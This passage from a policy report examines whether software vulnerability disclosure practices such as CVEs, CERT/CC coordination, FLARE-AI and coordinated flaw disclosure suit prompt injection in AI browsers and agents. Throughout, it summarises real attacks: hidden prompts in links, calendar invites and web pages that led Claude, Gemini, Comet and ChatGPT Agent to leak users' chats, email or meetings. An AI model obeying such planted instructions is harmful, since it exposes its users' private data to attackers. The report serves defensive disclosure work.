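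The reporters' commercial interests do not show that their findings were false. Microsoft confirmed HashJack, Opera reproduced Brave's attack in its own browser, and Perplexity changed Comet after several reports. Trail of Bits had reached a similar result while working for Perplexity. Cato also reported that HashJack failed on Atlas and Claude for Chrome, a result that did not help Cato sell protection.

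Vendors had interests too. Perplexity benefited if readers thought SquareX's research was fake, and Opera benefited if they thought its flaw was low-risk. In each dispute, a reproducible test is better evidence than either side's motives. The SquareX dispute went on longer partly because Perplexity said it had never been able to open the report.

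## Whether web disclosure norms suit weaknesses in a model

Two international standards describe the process that researchers borrowed from ordinary software security when they reported flaws in AI browsers: ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate and fix flaws in between. In practice the process runs smoothly when five things are true:

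| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| There is one identifiable flaw | Reviewers can recognise duplicates, and developers know what to fix |
| One vendor is responsible | The researcher knows whom to tell and with whom to agree a date |
| Anyone can reproduce the test | The vendor can confirm the report, and the researcher can confirm the fix |
| A patch ends the need for secrecy | Users can protect themselves by the time attackers read the details |
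| The flaw gets a CVE | Other organisations can track it |

Prompt injection in an AI browser can break all five of these assumptions. Ordinary bugs often break one too. For example, CERT/CC has spent decades coordinating flaws that affect many vendors at once.

### Testing the assumptions

Reviewers can sometimes divide an injection attack into separate bugs. The security company Oasis found an attack on Claude's website that used a link to open a new chat with a prompt already filled in. Formatting tags in the link hid part of the prompt. When the user pressed Enter, the hidden instructions made Claude search earlier conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's Anthropic account. An unchecked redirect on Anthropic's site let the attacker disguise the link as a genuine advert. Anthropic had fixed the injection and was still working on the upload and redirect flaws when TechRadar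 published *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*.

The flaw is harder to identify when a page tells an agent to forward an email. It could be the wording, the model's willingness to follow it or the lack of a confirmation step, and each has a different fix. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) offers a useful comparison with spam filters. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one miss tells the vendor little, but a repeatable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. By that standard, the reportable flaw in an AI browser would be a method of injection rather than one successful sentence.

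Responsibility is often split because a browser's maker may use another company's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Companies resolved only 38.4 per cent of the security testing firm Cobalt's findings in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of system it tests, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026). That rate covers AI applications of all kinds and had nearly doubled in a year. Cobalt attributes the low rate partly to the fact that fixing a flaw in a model often requires the model's vendor, and also to immature security processes and a shortage of staff who understand both security and AI.

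The same text may also work on several products, as LayerX's disguised game did on six. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Boucher and others reported that a single injection of imperceptible characters affected several companies' language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not release a fix at the time. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

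Reproducing an injection means measuring how often it works, and that rate can change when the vendor updates the model. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the original problem once the vendor has changed the model. Outsiders then can't check whether a particular update fixed a flaw or whether the flaw was as serious as the researcher believed.

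A hosted assistant fits the fourth assumption better than ordinary software in one respect. The vendor can change it on its own servers without users installing anything, so there is less reason to withhold details after a fix. But no patch fixes the whole class of weaknesses, so a published attack that no longer works can still help someone write one that does.

Keeping a weakness secret also achieves less when several people are likely to find it. Trail of Bits, Brave and LayerX each got Comet to leak information from Gmail between April and August 2025, by different routes. Ordinary software now has this problem too, so some of the pressure on disclosure deadlines is unrelated to prompt injection. A vendor told the security researcher Himanshu Anand that he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into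 working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anthropic has decided to publish serious flaws it reports to others after 30 days instead of 90, starting with reports it sends in January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) attributes the change partly to AI models increasingly finding the same bugs.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE

A CVE identifies one vulnerability, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, such as failing to check input. A model's tendency to follow a stranger's text looks more like a kind of mistake than a single vulnerability, and the CWE has an entry for prompt injection. According to that entry's guidance, as reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a different entry may fit when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted. This can happen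 in indirect injection, the usual attack on an AI browser.

The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the group's early view, which fits the programme's rule on imperfect filters, is that an injection should not generally get a CVE identifier for getting past a detector, but can get one for causing a familiar weakness, such as exposure of personal data. The group has also drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The CVE Board's minutes record its view that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

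CometJacking would qualify under this test because it sent private email to an outsider. HashJack in Chrome probably would not, because it only changed what the assistant wrote. Microsoft's decision to give EchoLeak a CVE is consistent with this approach.

Identifiers are harder to assign when browsers share a model. In CVE practice, a flaw in a shared component gets one identifier, while flaws that vendors can fix independently get one each. Three browsers that each lack a confirmation step would therefore get three identifiers. If the cause is the model they share, a single identifier would make more sense, but the working group's focus on applications makes that less likely. Readers of three separate records might not realise that the flaws had a common cause.

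Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability coordination at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in April 2026 that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program. Their involvement could help with flaws in shared models. A model maker that became a numbering authority would also be the first to decide whether flaws in its own models get CVE IDs, as other vendors already do for their products.

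### The case for keeping the norms

Many of the problems that researchers reported lay in the product around the model, which controls what text reaches the model, which files it can open, and which actions need the user's approval. Other people can reproduce these faults, and a developer can patch them on a known date. Piao and colleagues describe an argument for treating a problem as a vulnerability even when the attacker's text is the direct cause. Under this argument, a command that leaks private data exploits a vulnerability whether it targets a database or a language model, because it breaks a security property in both cases.

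Several later cases support this view. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented five flaws in coding agents, three in Anthropic's Claude Code and one each in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. The flaws were in the software that controls the agents' tools and permissions. One received a CVE, the Gemini flaw scored 10.0 on CVSS, and the vendors had fixed all five before Novee published, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性* (2026).

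The usual sequence has also worked for an attack written entirely in ordinary language. Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invite. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it summarised their private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, which the attacker could often read. Miggo reported the flaw privately and published after the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).

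Vendors can fix a vulnerability quickly even when attacks on it don't always succeed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to attack ChatGPT Agent, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Existing deadlines can also be extended. Under Anthropic's new policy, a vendor can negotiate more time when software is hard to deploy or when the fix requires a change to an internet standard. A vendor that has to retrain a model could reasonably ask for the same extension, so retraining alone doesn't require a new disclosure system.

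These successes are a biased sample, though, because they include only cases where someone found something to fix. A vendor that closes a report as intended behaviour never issues a patch, so the existing process looks better from Miggo's position than from LayerX's. Each fix also protected only one company's product. Zenity reported an attack on Comet through a calendar invite in late 2025, and Miggo published an attack on Gemini in January 2026. The normal process would not have prompted Perplexity or Google to ask whether other assistants that read calendars had the same problem.

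### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose reporting "flaws" instead of vulnerabilities, and define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states both in a model card, a public document that describes the system's purpose and known limits. The card should also cover any filters around the model.

The researcher sends the vendor sample inputs along with outputs that the system should not have produced. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then compares the behaviour with the card. It can reject the report as out of scope, as intended behaviour or as statistically weak, for instance because the sample is unrepresentative. The researcher can appeal any rejection to an independent panel. If the vendor's defence depends on confidential data, the panel can examine it without necessarily showing it to the researcher.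 When the vendor accepts a report, it keeps the samples and retests them periodically, since a later model can bring back an old problem.

An appeal would have helped ActiveFence, because Perplexity changed its verdict on ActiveFence's report only after ActiveFence had published. Bugcrowd already hears appeals, but under this proposal people independent of the vendor would decide them, and would have a written statement of what the product was supposed to do.

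The weakness is that the vendor writes that statement. Cattell and colleagues let vendors exclude known problems that they don't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. One of their examples is a language model with no protections, for which prompt injection is out of scope, and a browser maker could put the same exclusion in its card. They partly address this with a rule that once enough people use a system for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope even if the vendor never listed it. People use agentic browsers mainly to read and act on other people's pages, so a panel applying the rule would have good reason to hear an injection report.

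The proposal sets no embargo, but Cattell and colleagues cite as a model some researchers who told OpenAI privately about a flaw in ChatGPT and published after 90 days. The main trial was at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and submitted statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider the trial evidence that the approach is feasible at scale, but no maker of AI browsers appears to have adopted it.

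### One report for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and others, calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to get each report to everyone the flaw affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could use tags to distribute the reports. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with Llama 3.3, and a government agency to those with consequences for cybersecurity.

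FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, implements part of this plan. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By their count, a researcher would face at least 30 required fields across Anthropic's HackerOne form (5), Google's AI form (8), OpenAI's Bugcrowd form (4) and CERT/CC's form (13). FLARE-AI has six required fields and more than 20 optional ones.

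The reporter first says whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which FLARE-AI does not accept and directs to specialist authorities. The answers about harm and misuse determine the remaining questions. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the products the reporter named. The reporter chooses from dozens of developers, coordinators and public databases, or downloads the file and sends it to them directly. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on a server, where a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

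The reporting form from Longpre and colleagues has no built-in embargo. Reporters state whether, when and where they plan to publish, and any deadline comes from a recipient, such as CERT/CC, which sets 45 days. The researchers added this question because recipients said it was important for setting priorities, yet only CERT/CC and Google had asked it.

Security researchers have so far tried prototypes of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several organisations have promised to connect to it, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes it as early-stage and dependent on labs choosing to take part.

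Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a body with more authority, an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each report against a shared standard, notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the labs a limited period to fix the problem. After that, the researcher could publish and receive a lab-funded bounty. Nobody runs such a clearinghouse yet. The proposal concerns jailbreaks, but simultaneous notice and independent grading would also have helped with HashJack, which one vendor rated low and another critical.

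Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an arrangement for sharing information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use it. The arrangement is of limited help to a browser maker outside the forum.

### The UK's work on bypassed safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC took a more cautious approach in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, published on 2 September 2025. They considered how software disclosure practices could apply to ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. The post includes indirect prompt injection among these bypasses, as shown by a passage quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026).

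Professional Security reports two suggested kinds of programme, one that pays a bounty and one for disclosure. In both, the researcher reports to the developer, who reviews the report and handles any fix. Before opening a programme, the developer should define its scope, do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs.

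Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute, who wrote the post, welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. They also warned that reviewing reports could be expensive and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

The post leaves open how public the programmes should be and how to handle an attack that works on several models, so it gives no general rule for ending an embargo. It also leaves open how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be deployed. The maker of an AI browser is better placed to judge severity because it knows which accounts and actions its agent can reach, while the company that supplies the model may not.

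### Legal protection for researchers

Security testing can break computer misuse laws or a product's terms of use, even when the researcher intends to report the results. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk. Longpre and colleagues note that US copyright law also has limited exemptions for research on protected systems.

Trying to get harmful output from a model can violate the vendor's usage policy, even in the researcher's own account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that safe harbours may not clearly cover this testing, because vendors often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer that protection. A researcher who tests injection with their own accounts and harmless goals faces less risk, but some of the same doubt remains if the programme excludes all "model issues", unless its safe harbour covers them anyway, as OpenAI's does.

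A vendor can promise only not to pursue its own legal claims against a researcher. Brave's first demonstration against Comet involved a Reddit comment and a Gmail account, and Perplexity could not give permission on behalf of Reddit or Google. Researchers can avoid much of the legal risk by building their own test pages, although vendors may find the results less convincing.

Secrecy agreements can be a greater obstacle when a flaw affects several products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties for biological and other mass-casualty weapons bind participants to secrecy. Anthropic's participants can't disclose even resolved findings without the company's consent, and it is unclear whether they may warn a second vendor. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks pays nothing but has no such agreement. Anyone can report a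 jailbreak, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Similar permission to warn other vendors would help anyone who finds an injection that works on several browsers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a legal reason not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a danger could later help someone sue them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave acknowledge that poor organisation could also explain the silence.

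### One injection in three browsers

Suppose three companies make browsers A, B and C, all using one model hosted by a fourth company. A researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make the browsers' agents forward the user's email to an attacker. The browsers filter pages and instruct the model differently, so the same text works in 50 per cent of attempts on A, 20 per cent on B and 5 per cent on C.

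Today the researcher would probably report it to A's maker first. To warn the others, they would have to test each browser and file separate reports, provided that A's programme allowed them to discuss the flaw. The model company might offer only a feedback form. If each browser maker's reviewer tries the attack five times, the chance of seeing it work at least once is:

- **Browser A:** 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9 per cent
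- **Browser B:** 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2 per cent
- **Browser C:** 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6 per cent

The chance that all three reviewers see the attack succeed is 0.969 × 0.672 × 0.226, or about 15 per cent. In the other 85 per cent of cases, at least one company would wrongly conclude that the attack does not work on its browser. A's maker might add a confirmation step while C's maker closes the report as Not Reproducible. The researcher could then reasonably publish the flaw in C, but that would also reveal the attack to anyone targeting B.

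With FLARE-AI and CERT/CC, the same report would travel differently:

| Stage | Today | FLARE-AI with CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Up to four submissions under four sets of rules | One submission to all four companies and CERT/CC |
| Evidence | Each reviewer may see results for one browser | Every reviewer can see all three success rates |
| Verdict | Each company decides alone | Each company still decides, but CERT/CC makes its own assessment |
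| Fix | The model company may never hear of the flaw | The model company can start work when the browser makers do |
| Publication | The researcher negotiates with each company | CERT/CC sets one date, normally 45 days after the report |

The change would matter most to C's users. C's reviewer would know that the attack works about one time in twenty on C and far more often on A, so five failed attempts would not be a reason to close the report. C's maker could still call the behaviour intended, because neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can make a vendor accept a flaw. Coordinated flaw disclosure would let the researcher take that decision to a panel.

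Under the shared process, four companies would hold the working text, so it could leak from any of them. The model company might also compete with the browser makers, as Google does by selling Gemini and making Chrome, and a small browser maker may not want a rival to learn about its flaws first.

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to limit leaks when a critical flaw affects widely used software. The software's maintainers would confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by using AI models to look for ways around it. Other organisations would then learn about the flaw in stages, depending on their role in protecting others, how much time they need and how well they can keep the details secret. In this example, the model company and the three browser makers would hear first, and large customers later.

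OpenAI designed that plan for code, where the later stages can begin once a patch is finished. The three browser makers could each add a confirmation step within 45 days, but retraining the model might take longer and would not guarantee that it ignored a reworded attack. CERT/CC might therefore have to publish while the model still followed the hidden text. Users of A, B and C would have some protection by then, but users of a fourth browser the researcher had never tested would not.
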